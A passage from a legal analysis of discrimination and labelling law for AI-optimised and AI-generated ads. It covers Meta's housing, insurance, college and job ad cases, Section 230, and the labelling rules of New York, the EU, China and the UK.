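A landlord who deliberately excludes a protected group from seeing a housing ad commits disparate treatment, even if the platform designed the targeting option and offered it to everyone. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Meta Reaches Settlement Regarding Housing Ads* warns advertisers that a targeting tool isn't necessarily legal just because a platform provides it. Since October 2018, Meta has required anyone who places a housing ad to certify that they comply with anti-discrimination law. If a landlord evaded the restrictions by not declaring that an ad was for housing, that would be strong evidence against the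 landlord and would help Meta blame the landlord.

AI-generated pictures create a less obvious risk. In 1991 a federal appeals court allowed a case against The New York Times to proceed over property ads in which almost all the models were white. It held that such pictures could signal a racial preference to an ordinary reader, and it did not require proof that anybody had intended this. Suppose a landlord supplies photographs of empty flats, and an ad tool adds white couples to all of them because those versions get more clicks. Both the landlord and the platform could be liable, the landlord for causing the ads to be published and the platform for publishing them. The landlord's ignorance of the tool's choice would probably be no defence if readers would see a preference in the ads. A single generated couple is unlikely to signal a preference, but a campaign with 40 versions and no Black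 tenants in any of them could.

Skewed delivery is harder to attribute to the landlord. A landlord is normally liable for discrimination by an agent, such as a letting agent who turns families away, even if the landlord didn't know about it. But an agent acts under the control of the person they represent, and a landlord can't control Meta's auction. The landlord may not be able to detect a racial skew either, since Meta's reports don't cover race. ProPublica interviewed employers who were surprised to learn that they couldn't reach a diverse audience on Facebook even when they tried.

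A plaintiff could instead argue that the landlord's decision to advertise only on Meta has a disparate impact. The plaintiff would have to prove that this decision caused the skew and kept people from learning about the flats. The landlord could answer that the ads were an efficient way to fill them. The plaintiff might still win by showing that an equally effective alternative, such as listing the flats on a public rental site, would have reached a more representative group. No American court appears to have held a landlord liable on this basis.

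The case would be stronger against a company that manages thousands of flats and has data on who applies for them. If it saw applications from Black renters fall sharply after moving all its advertising to an automated campaign, and left the campaign unchanged, it could no longer claim that the effect was hidden. It might also face a claim of intentional discrimination if its emails showed that it welcomed the result.

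## Job, insurance and college ads: discrimination claims outside housing

The Fair Housing Act doesn't cover someone who isn't shown an ad for life insurance, a university or a job, so people have turned to other laws. Courts in California and the District of Columbia have let two such cases against Meta continue, but neither appears to have reached trial, so the accusations remain unproven. In 2025, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France concluded that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminates by sex. All four disputes concern what Meta's own software does, as well as what advertisers ask of it.

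### Insurance ads and intentional discrimination

Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old Facebook user with no life insurance, sued Facebook in 2020 for not showing her several insurance ads. According to the allegations summarised in the California Court of Appeal's *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), one ad went only to people aged 25 to 45. Another went only to men aged 30 to 49, which excluded her only because of her sex.

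Liapes relied on California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which entitles people to full and equal services from any business regardless of sex, race and similar traits. Courts have extended it to arbitrary age discrimination. Except in some disability cases, the plaintiff must prove that the business discriminated intentionally. Facebook argued that its tools were neutral and at most affected some groups more than others. The trial judge agreed, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 21 September 2023.

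The appeal judges considered three tools. Audience Selection required advertisers to set an age range and sex for each ad. The default included all adults, but Facebook's training material advised businesses with mostly female customers to "set your audience to reach women and exclude men". The lookalike tool allegedly used age and sex directly to find people who resembled an advertiser's customers. The delivery algorithm allegedly weighted both traits heavily even when the advertiser had excluded nobody. The judges held that software that expressly uses a protected trait to decide who sees an ad is not neutral, so Liapes had alleged disparate treatment.

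Liapes would have had a weaker case if the software had relied on proxies for age and sex, because under the Unruh Act a skewed audience can be evidence of intentional discrimination but is not a violation by itself.

Facebook also said it had only followed the advertisers' choices. The judges replied that Facebook had designed the menus, encouraged advertisers to use them and kept the power to reject a restricted ad. They also rejected its commercial interest in showing relevant ads as an excuse. A business may favour customers who meet a condition anybody could meet, such as presenting a coupon, but being a man under 50 is not such a condition.

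Facebook also argued that Liapes had suffered no harm, because insurers might have shown her different and perhaps better ads. The judges left that question for the evidence stage. She had named particular ads and said she was ready to buy insurance, and that was enough for the Californian court. Neuhtah Opiotennione's similar suit over housing ads, however, failed in federal court.

Liapes may also argue that Facebook aided discrimination by the insurers. Facebook's knowledge was easier to allege here than in Bouck because nobody had to judge whether an ad was true. Facebook's system stored the age limits as settings and allegedly identified which advertisers sold insurance.

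Goldman (2023), in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, argues that the ruling in Liapes v. Facebook threatens all ad targeting by age or sex, and notes that life insurers routinely set different prices by both. ICLE (2023), a law and economics research centre, supported Facebook's request for review and warned of a "boundless theory of liability". The California Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to *Supreme Court of California Denies Facebook's Request to Review Liapes v. Facebook* by Outten & Golden, one of the law firms representing Liapes.

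Goldman's point about prices is not very strong, because charging a woman of 48 a different price differs from hiding the product from her. The worry about breadth is more serious. Facebook's training material gave the example of a bridal shop that might choose to reach only women, and it is hard to see why that should be unlawful. The Act forbids only arbitrary or unreasonable distinctions, but Facebook had not argued that any public policy justified its system, so the judges did not have to say where the limit lies. The Act sets minimum damages of $4,000 for each offence, so a mistake about that limit could let a class of 100,000 users claim at least $400 million.

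### The audit of college ads

Black students make up 25% of enrollment at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. Researchers have linked for-profit colleges to lower earnings and more loan defaults, and critics have accused the colleges of recruiting disproportionately from racial minorities. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) tested whether Meta's ad delivery reproduces this pattern when an advertiser doesn't ask for it.

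The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with public universities that also offered online degrees and admitted most applicants. The two ads in each pair ran at the same time for 24 hours, each with a $50 budget, and targeted the same audience, which was half Black and half white. The researchers inferred viewers' race with the voter-record method that Ali and colleagues had used for housing ads. The ads' wording differed only in the college's name, and their pictures showed a campus or a logo, with no people.

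Rival bids and the mix of people online affect both ads in a pair equally. The researchers therefore compared the ads with each other:

D = Black share of the for-profit ad's audience − Black share of the public ad's audience

If both audiences are 60% Black, D is zero and the test shows no skew. In one run with ads for Strayer University and Colorado State, D was 7 percentage points. Even with 1,500 viewers per ad, the fewest in these experiments, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries.

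| For-profit college (share of Black students) | Public university (share of Black students) | Runs with a statistically significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Strayer (79%) | Colorado State (7%) | 2 of 2 |
| American InterContinental (29%) | Fort Hays State (2%) | 1 of 2 |
| Monroe (42%) | Arizona State (7%) | 2 of 2 |

In all six runs, the for-profit ad reached the larger share of Black users. The researchers then used pictures from the colleges' real ads, with a Black student for the for-profit college and a white student for the public one. With these pictures, the gap was significant for all three pairs and was 11 points for the Strayer pair. An ad generator that adds faces to a picture could therefore change who sees the ad, even if the advertiser doesn't change the targeting.

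Imana and colleagues also tested ads for three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. DeVry's ad reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for the Colorado State ad it was paired with. The racial gap was significant in two of the three pairs tested.

The audit doesn't show that Meta's model uses race. The model may have learned from earlier clicks on similar colleges, and past recruiting had influenced those clicks. The researchers accept that familiarity with a college's brand or ties to its former students could also matter, although they tried to limit this by choosing non-elite colleges and a large random audience. These explanations would help Meta against a claim of intentional discrimination, but much less against one of disparate impact. With so few colleges, the audit is good evidence of a skew but a poor measure of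 its usual size. Meta's Variance Reduction System did not cover education ads.

### A civil rights claim under consumer law

Federal law forbids racial discrimination by colleges that receive federal money, but this ban does not cover Meta, which is not a college. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, sued Meta under local law instead. Its *Complaint* (2025), filed on 11 February, accuses the company of steering ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public colleges towards white users.

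The District's Human Rights Act forbids businesses open to the public, including online ones, from denying anyone equal enjoyment of their services wholly or partly because of race. The group argues that personalised ads are one of Meta's services to users. A business that breaks the Act in its dealings with consumers can also be committing an unlawful trade practice under the District's consumer protection law. The group separately claims that Meta deceives users by telling them it picks ads for their relevance and value without disclosing that race affects the choice.

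Under consumer law, the group does not have to prove that Meta meant to deceive anyone or that anyone believed the statements. A public interest organisation can also sue on behalf of a class of consumers, so no individual has to prove which ads she missed.

*Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025) finds a precedent in two FTC decisions from 1968. The FTC held that landlords had deceived the public by advertising homes without disclosing that they would not rent to Black tenants. Brody formerly led the legal team that developed the case against Meta. The comparison is fair with respect to nondisclosure, but the landlords had a policy they could have disclosed, and Meta would presumably deny having any policy on race.

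On 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court rejected all of Meta's arguments for dismissal (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Meta said the group had not identified the consumers it represented, but Williams accepted Black users of Facebook and Instagram in the District as a clear enough class. Meta also wanted her to apply a narrower clause about ads that indicate a business will refuse certain people. She held the clause irrelevant because the complaint was about the delivery of ads, not their wording.

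Meta also argued that the group had not alleged intentional discrimination or an unjustified disparate impact. Williams found that the group had connected a disparity to a specific practice, the delivery algorithm. Brody reads the order as accepting both kinds of claim, though Williams's reasoning on this point deals only with impact.

Williams's answer on deception is the least convincing part. Meta argued that its statements were not misleading as a matter of law, and she replied that the group did not have to prove that any consumer was misled. But a statement must be capable of misleading people. If "relevant" means "likely to get a click", Meta could say its description was accurate even if race influenced the prediction.

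That defence would help less against the discrimination claim. Brody cites railway cases from 1941 and 1950 in which the Supreme Court refused to let low average demand among Black passengers justify denying service to an individual. By the same logic, a Black user who wants to attend a public university should not miss its ads because other Black users clicked less often.

Meta's answer to the complaint was due by 14 August 2025. The case was still pending that November, and no later ruling appears to be public. The Equal Rights Center will need more evidence than the audit, because Imana and colleagues used voters from North Carolina and Florida, not the District. Meta has already objected that the complaint does not say how many Black users in the District received the ads. Williams treated that objection as a question about the merits, so Meta is likely to raise it again.

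### Why Section 230 did not protect Meta

In Liapes, the court applied the material contribution test from the Roommates.com case. Roommates.com had required users to state their sex and family status, then used the answers to decide which listings other people could see. Facebook likewise required users to give their age and sex, required advertisers to make selections based on those traits, and allegedly used the traits again when delivering ads. The court concluded that Facebook had helped develop the content. Facebook argued that advertisers had written the ads and that its tools were neutral, but the court said that Facebook could be a content provider too, and that a tool is not neutral if it requires people to use discriminatory criteria.

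Calling an audience "content" is awkward because the words of the insurance ads were lawful and Facebook had not changed them. Williams gave a simpler explanation, following another judge of her court who had held in 2024 that Section 230 protects a social media company only from claims over harm that originates in other people's content. The college ads were harmless by themselves, and the alleged harm came from how Meta distributed them. She added that it was not enough for Meta to show that the harm could not have happened without the ads.

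If courts took this reasoning too far, little of Section 230 would remain, because lawyers can describe almost any complaint about a recommended post as a complaint about distribution. In Suddeth, Judge Seeborg refused to let plaintiffs avoid the statute that way. The results are compatible, because the scam ads in Suddeth were false no matter who saw them, while a truthful college ad becomes a legal problem only because of how its audience is chosen. Higher courts may still disagree. The District's highest court has not ruled on the question, and federal courts do not have to follow a California court's reading of a federal statute.

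### Job ads in the Netherlands and France

The European complaints began with the campaign group Global Witness, which placed real job ads on Facebook in several countries in 2022 and 2023. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6% for jobs such as preschool teacher.

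On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that this evidence created a presumption of indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. Meta's Irish company, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, then had to rebut the presumption and failed. The company accepted that data on sex could be part of the algorithm but did not disprove that this could reinforce stereotypes. The institute held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it, according to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, a summary by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira.

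Meta defended itself publicly by saying that it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by sex. That didn't answer a complaint about how the ads were delivered, and if anything it made the skew harder to blame on advertisers. The duty to monitor also gives Meta a reason to measure its audiences, because a platform that has never done so has no evidence to rebut the presumption.

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent public body that handles discrimination complaints, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Meta's system for job ads treats users differently because of their sex, Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The agency recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make job ads non-discriminatory and gave them three months to report what they had done. "We disagree with this decision and are assessing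 our options," Meta said in the Reuters text carried by LexisNexis.

Both bodies called the discrimination indirect, a milder classification than in Liapes, where the delivery algorithm's express use of sex amounted to intentional discrimination. European law lets a company justify indirect discrimination by showing a legitimate aim and proportionate means, but allows very few exceptions for direct discrimination. A complainant who proved that Meta's model uses sex as an input to decide who sees a job ad could argue that the discrimination is direct.

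Neither body can compel Meta to change the algorithm. The Dutch institute's decisions are not legally binding, although it may ask a court to prohibit unlawful conduct. If a company ignores a recommendation, the French body can issue a formal demand and then publish a special report, but it cannot impose a fine. Complainants can use either decision as evidence in court. The French deadline passed in early 2026, and Meta does not appear to have announced any change to job ads in response. Meta would struggle to argue that a correction is technically impossible, since it had already extended the Variance Reduction System to American job ads.

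### When the optimiser includes people in the audience

The investors in Bouck tried to use Liapes for the opposite complaint, that Meta had aimed scam ads at them because of their race or national origin. Seeborg dismissed this claim in March 2026, in a passage Goldman quotes: "Far from encountering an exclusionary practice, they encountered an inclusionary one". He refused to treat Liapes as a general ban on targeting by protected traits.

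On that reading, the Unruh Act would do little about the capsule ad. An older woman who wasted $30 on the capsules would have no claim under it, because the ad's targeting included her. The targeting excluded a 30-year-old man, but he missed only a misleading ad.

The woman could try to reframe her complaint as one about exclusion. In the auction described earlier, the capsule ad took the place of a rival ad that the man saw. If the rival ad offered something valuable, such as cheaper insurance, she could argue that the system had denied her that ad because of her age or sex. She would have to find out what the ad was, and only the platform has that record. The Equal Rights Center makes this kind of claim when it alleges that Black users were steered towards for-profit colleges and lost information about public ones.

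Seeborg's distinction can also be challenged. The Act entitles people to "full and equal" services, and someone whose feed is full of scams because of her national origin arguably gets a worse service than other users. In lending, American courts have accepted claims of "reverse redlining", in which a lender targets minority neighbourhoods with abusive loans instead of refusing to lend there. However, those claims rest mainly on housing and credit statutes, which do not cover supplements.

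Consumer law is a better fit, since the FTC judges an ad directed at a particular group by how that group would understand it. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive goes further for people who are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity. If a trader could reasonably foresee that a practice would distort the behaviour of only such a group, courts judge it from the viewpoint of the group's average member, even if nobody chose to target that group. After three weeks of Meta's reports, the capsule seller would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen its audience of older women.

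Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A regulator would not have to prove that anybody at the platform intended this effect. Under the Act's introductory text, ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself a harmful manipulative practice, but a misleading ad does not comply. Losing $30 is probably not significant harm, but giving up a prescribed medicine because of the ad could be. The regulator would still have to show that the system had exploited the buyers' age and had not merely found willing customers.

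## Rules that require AI-made ads to be labelled

The EU's AI Act also requires labels on some AI-made content, including ads that are not exploitative. New York and China have their own labelling laws. The United Kingdom has no specific labelling rule for AI-made ads, so advertisers there must disclose their use of AI only if people would otherwise be misled.

| | What triggers the duty | Who must label | Main exceptions | Penalty |
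|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | An invented person who looks real | The advertiser, if it knows | Audio ads, pure translation, most ads for films and games | $1,000, then $5,000 |
| EU | Any AI output (hidden mark); deepfakes (visible label) | The system's provider adds the mark, and the business using the system adds the label | Standard editing needs no mark; evidently creative works need a lighter label | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
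| China | AI-made text, pictures, sound and video | The provider, the platform and whoever publishes the content | The provider may leave off the visible label if a user asks | Depends on other laws |
| UK | An ad that would mislead without disclosure | The advertiser | None needed | An ASA ruling, or a CMA fine if the ad breaks consumer law |

### What needs a label

New York's law, which took effect on 9 June 2026, requires a label when an advertiser knows that its ad contains a "synthetic performer", whether or not the ad misleads anyone. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset intended to look like a human performer who isn't recognisable as any real one. According to the law firm Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), an AI-written headline or an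 AI-generated landscape needs no label. The seller of joint capsules could therefore run the AI-written claim "clinically proven" without a label, but would need one if it knew that the ad tool had added a 64-year-old woman who doesn't exist.

The scam ads with Savita Subramanian would fall outside this law because she is a recognisable person, although other New York laws protect people's likenesses. REI's bicycle ad is a harder case because Meta's software had altered a real model's face. Croke Fairchild thinks the law may apply if the original person is no longer recognisable.

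In the EU, the visible label requirement applies to deepfakes. The AI Act defines these as AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A fake Subramanian easily fits this definition, and a realistic picture of a product can too. The 64-year-old woman doesn't resemble a particular person, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) probably cover her. According to the European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, the final version extends to subjects that could plausibly exist. The guidelines don't bind courts, which could read the word "existing" more strictly.

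Text needs a visible label only if its purpose is to inform the public on matters of public interest, and "clinically proven" in a capsule ad probably doesn't have that purpose. An evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work needs only a disclosure that doesn't spoil it. Mondaq's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) transparency obligations*, which discusses the draft guidelines, infers from the word "evidently" that any ambiguity rules out this lighter treatment. An advertiser would struggle to claim this treatment for a realistic picture of a woman holding her knee.

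China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, are the broadest. They require visible labels on the output of AI services that could confuse the public, including writing tools as well as image generators. An AI-written claim such as "clinically proven" could therefore need a label. China's 2023 measures on internet advertising separately require ads to be recognisable as ads, so a viewer may see one label for the advertising and another for the AI.

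In the UK, CAP tells advertisers to ask whether the audience would be misled if the ad didn't disclose the AI and, if so, whether the disclosure would clarify the ad's message or contradict it (quoted in RPC's *CAP issues guidance on use of AI in ads*, 2025). ISBA, a trade body for advertisers, has a principle that may be stricter. ISBA asks for transparency wherever AI features prominently and consumers are unlikely to notice it, whether or not anyone would be misled.

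### When the European duties began

The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The requirement to visibly label deepfakes still starts on 2 August 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*. Businesses don't have to label content generated before then.

The Omnibus extended the deadline for the hidden mark, a machine-readable signal in the file that identifies it as AI-made. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, while newer ones had to comply from the start. Both duties now apply to old and new systems.

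### Who has to add the label

The AI Act divides disclosure duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system for business under its own authority. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), the provider must make its output detectable as AI-made, and the deployer must tell the audience about deepfakes. If the capsule seller asks Meta's tool for a picture of a woman with stiff joints, Meta must mark the file and the seller must label the ad.

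The deployer is harder to identify when the advertiser doesn't run the tool. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* reports that the guidelines discuss a company that commissions an ad from an agency but doesn't control how the agency works. Under the Act's definition, the agency would then be the deployer. Under the guidelines, one business can also be both provider and deployer.

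If Meta adds a generated person to an ad without telling the advertiser, it seems right that Meta should have to add both the mark and the label, because it would have built the system, decided to use it on the ad and published the result. Meta could reply that the advertiser had accepted the tool in its settings or under Meta's terms. That argument is reasonable if the advertiser left a clearly described feature on, but poor if Meta enrolled the advertiser, as REI says happened to it.

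New York's law may leave nobody responsible in the same situation. The duty applies to a business that sells the advertised product, makes the ad and has "actual knowledge" of the synthetic performer. REI's ad ran in June 2026, just after the law took effect, but REI says it didn't know what Meta's software had done. The law also exempts any medium that only publishes an ad. Croke Fairchild says a platform that creates the ad can't rely on this exemption, but Meta may not need it, because Meta doesn't sell bicycles and the duty probably never applied to it. REI did know once customers had complained, so any duty to label the ad would have begun then.

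An earlier version of the bill counted the knowledge of an advertiser's "agent or employee" as the advertiser's own. Legislators removed those words, which New York might have used to argue that Meta was REI's agent. The final wording gives advertisers some reason not to find out what their tools are doing. Croke Fairchild still advises keeping records of how each ad was made, partly because deliberate ignorance would look bad in court.

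China avoids much of this problem by giving duties to everyone involved. The provider must add a visible label and hidden data, and whoever publishes the content must declare that it is AI-made. The platform must check the file for hidden data and label the content as AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected of being AI-made, depending on the evidence. A provider may supply an unlabelled version if a user asks for one, but it must make clear that the user has a duty to label the content, and it must keep a record for at least six months. When a platform's own model alters an ad, the platform is the provider and can't blame the advertiser for failing to declare a change the advertiser didn't know about.

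The 2023 advertising measures also require businesses that publish ads by algorithm to archive their algorithms' rules and the ads' delivery records for at least three years. Such records would have helped Andrew Forrest in California, where Meta had lost the data on how it optimised the scam ads.

Under the UK's CAP Code, the advertiser would be responsible for a misleading omission even if the platform had added the picture. Golden Vape, for example, was responsible for an ad made entirely by someone else.

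### What a missing label could cost

New York's law doesn't define a single violation, so its small fines could add up. The capsule seller would owe $1,000 for knowingly running 40 versions with unlabelled synthetic women if the whole campaign counted as one violation, or $196,000 if each version counted separately. The law also doesn't specify who enforces it, though Croke Fairchild expects the state's attorney general to do so. In August 2026 the firm knew of no major lawsuit challenging the law and no official guidance on it.

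*Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026) names the actors' union SAG-AFTRA as the law's biggest supporter. The 4A's, an association of advertising agencies, had warned of "compliance uncertainty", and the unclear penalties suggest the warning was reasonable.

The EU's maximum fine is much higher. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026) gives it as 3% of turnover, which would be about $3.5 billion for Meta even on its 2022 revenue. The Act's limit is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small businesses, so a capsule seller with annual sales of €400,000 would risk at most €12,000.

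China's labelling measures leave penalties to other laws. Under the country's Advertising Law, the fine for a false ad is three to five times what the ad cost. For an ad that ran for three weeks at $50 a day, that would be $3,150 to $5,250, although the authorities can instead impose a fine of 200,000 to 1 million yuan if the cost is clearly too low or impossible to calculate. Labelling the ad as AI-made wouldn't prevent the fine, which is for the false claim.

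### Why a label does not cure a false claim

CAP gives the example of a cosmetics ad with an AI-generated image that shows a better result than the product achieves. CAP considers the ad misleading even though the advertiser uses an AI label to try to correct the impression.

Viewers want to know what the cream does, but the label only covers how the picture was made. Suppose the cream makes wrinkles slightly fainter and the picture shows them gone. A viewer who reads "AI-generated" may still take the picture as an honest illustration of the result, much as people accept a drawing in an instruction manual. A disclosure could correct this only by admitting that the cream works less well than shown, which would contradict the ad. CAP's second question is meant to identify such cases.

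The answer is the same under American law. Loeb & Loeb's *AI-Generated Advertising* compares such pictures to a shaving cream commercial that seemed to show the product softening sandpaper. The surface was a prop, and the Supreme Court ruled against the advertiser, Colgate-Palmolive, in 1965. Telling viewers about the prop might have fixed the fake demonstration, but it would not have helped if the cream couldn't soften sandpaper at all. The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body, took a similar view of mascara ads in which models wore lash inserts, because consumers treated the lashes as evidence of what the mascara could do.

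If the invented woman of 64 poses as a customer and says the capsules cured her knees, a label reading "AI-generated performer" may satisfy New York's law. But an FTC rule bans fabricated consumer testimonials, and Croke Fairchild stresses that labelling the speaker doesn't make such a testimonial lawful.

A label helps when an ad would mislead people only about whether something is real. CAP gives the examples of a comic deepfake and an AI-generated influencer. The Advertising Association's *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026), a voluntary British guide, recommends labels where content might confuse people, but says that clearly misleading content should never run, labelled or not. It classes AI-generated health claims as high risk and recommends several stages of review and a senior executive's approval for them. It also suggests that platforms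 consider safeguards to help small businesses review their ads.

### The platforms' own labels

In 2024, Meta began adding an "AI info" label to ads made or significantly edited with its own generative tools. Meta said in early 2025 that the label usually appeared in the ad's three-dot menu, but appeared next to the word "Sponsored" if the tool had generated a photorealistic person. TikTok labels ads made with its Symphony tools and requires advertisers to disclose other realistic AI content. Google puts an invisible watermark in images that its ad tools generate. To identify AI images made with other tools, platforms generally rely on the advertiser's declaration or on signals in the file.

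An advertiser can't safely rely on these platform labels to meet its own disclosure duty. According to Loeb & Loeb, the visible disclosure required in the EU cannot rely solely on platform labels or metadata. New York requires a conspicuous disclosure in the ad itself, and few people open a menu to find out how a picture was made. Even when "AI info" appears beside "Sponsored", viewers can't learn from it that a person in the picture is invented. A watermark that only software can read may meet the provider's duty under the AI Act, but it doesn't inform the audience.

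The labels also weaken any claim that a platform can't track its own changes. If Meta can identify pictures in which its system has generated a person and label them for viewers, it could presumably notify the advertiser before the ad runs. The advertiser could then reject the picture, and in New York would have the knowledge that triggers the duty to label it.

### Has federal policy displaced the state laws?

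By early December 2026, federal policy had not overridden New York's law or any other state law on labelling AI-made ads. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025, hours after New York's governor signed the labelling law. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones, including any that might compel AI developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. That description could cover ad-labelling laws, but ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explains that state laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts.

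The order also told the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC and the Commerce Department both missed the 11 March deadline, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The FTC published its proposal on steered outputs in July, but the announcement did not mention ad labels.

The FTC's theory would be a weak argument against a labelling law. A state law conflicts with the ban on deception if it makes a company deceive people, and a truthful label informs them. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that, under the proposal, a company can avoid liability by being open about how it steers its model, and that state transparency laws can arguably coexist with the proposal. The International Center for Law & Economics, which had supported Facebook in Liapes,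 told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to also comply with the FTC Act. IAPP's *A view from DC* adds that a policy statement is only guidance and can't create new power to override state law.

Federal attempts to override state AI laws have not deterred states from passing them. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly doing so. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still described the FTC's statement as a proposal and noted that none of the main federal attempts was a statute.

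Congress could change this, but the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, probably wouldn't affect New York's law. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would preserve rules for businesses that use AI. In November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed also letting states keep stricter rules than the federal ones.

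The First Amendment is a more serious threat to New York's law. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has let states require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in ads if they are reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. "This person is AI-generated" is factual, but New York requires the label even when nobody would be deceived, so an advertiser could argue that the law goes further than preventing deception can justify. The UK's approach would be easier to defend on this ground because it requires disclosure only where leaving it out would mislead.
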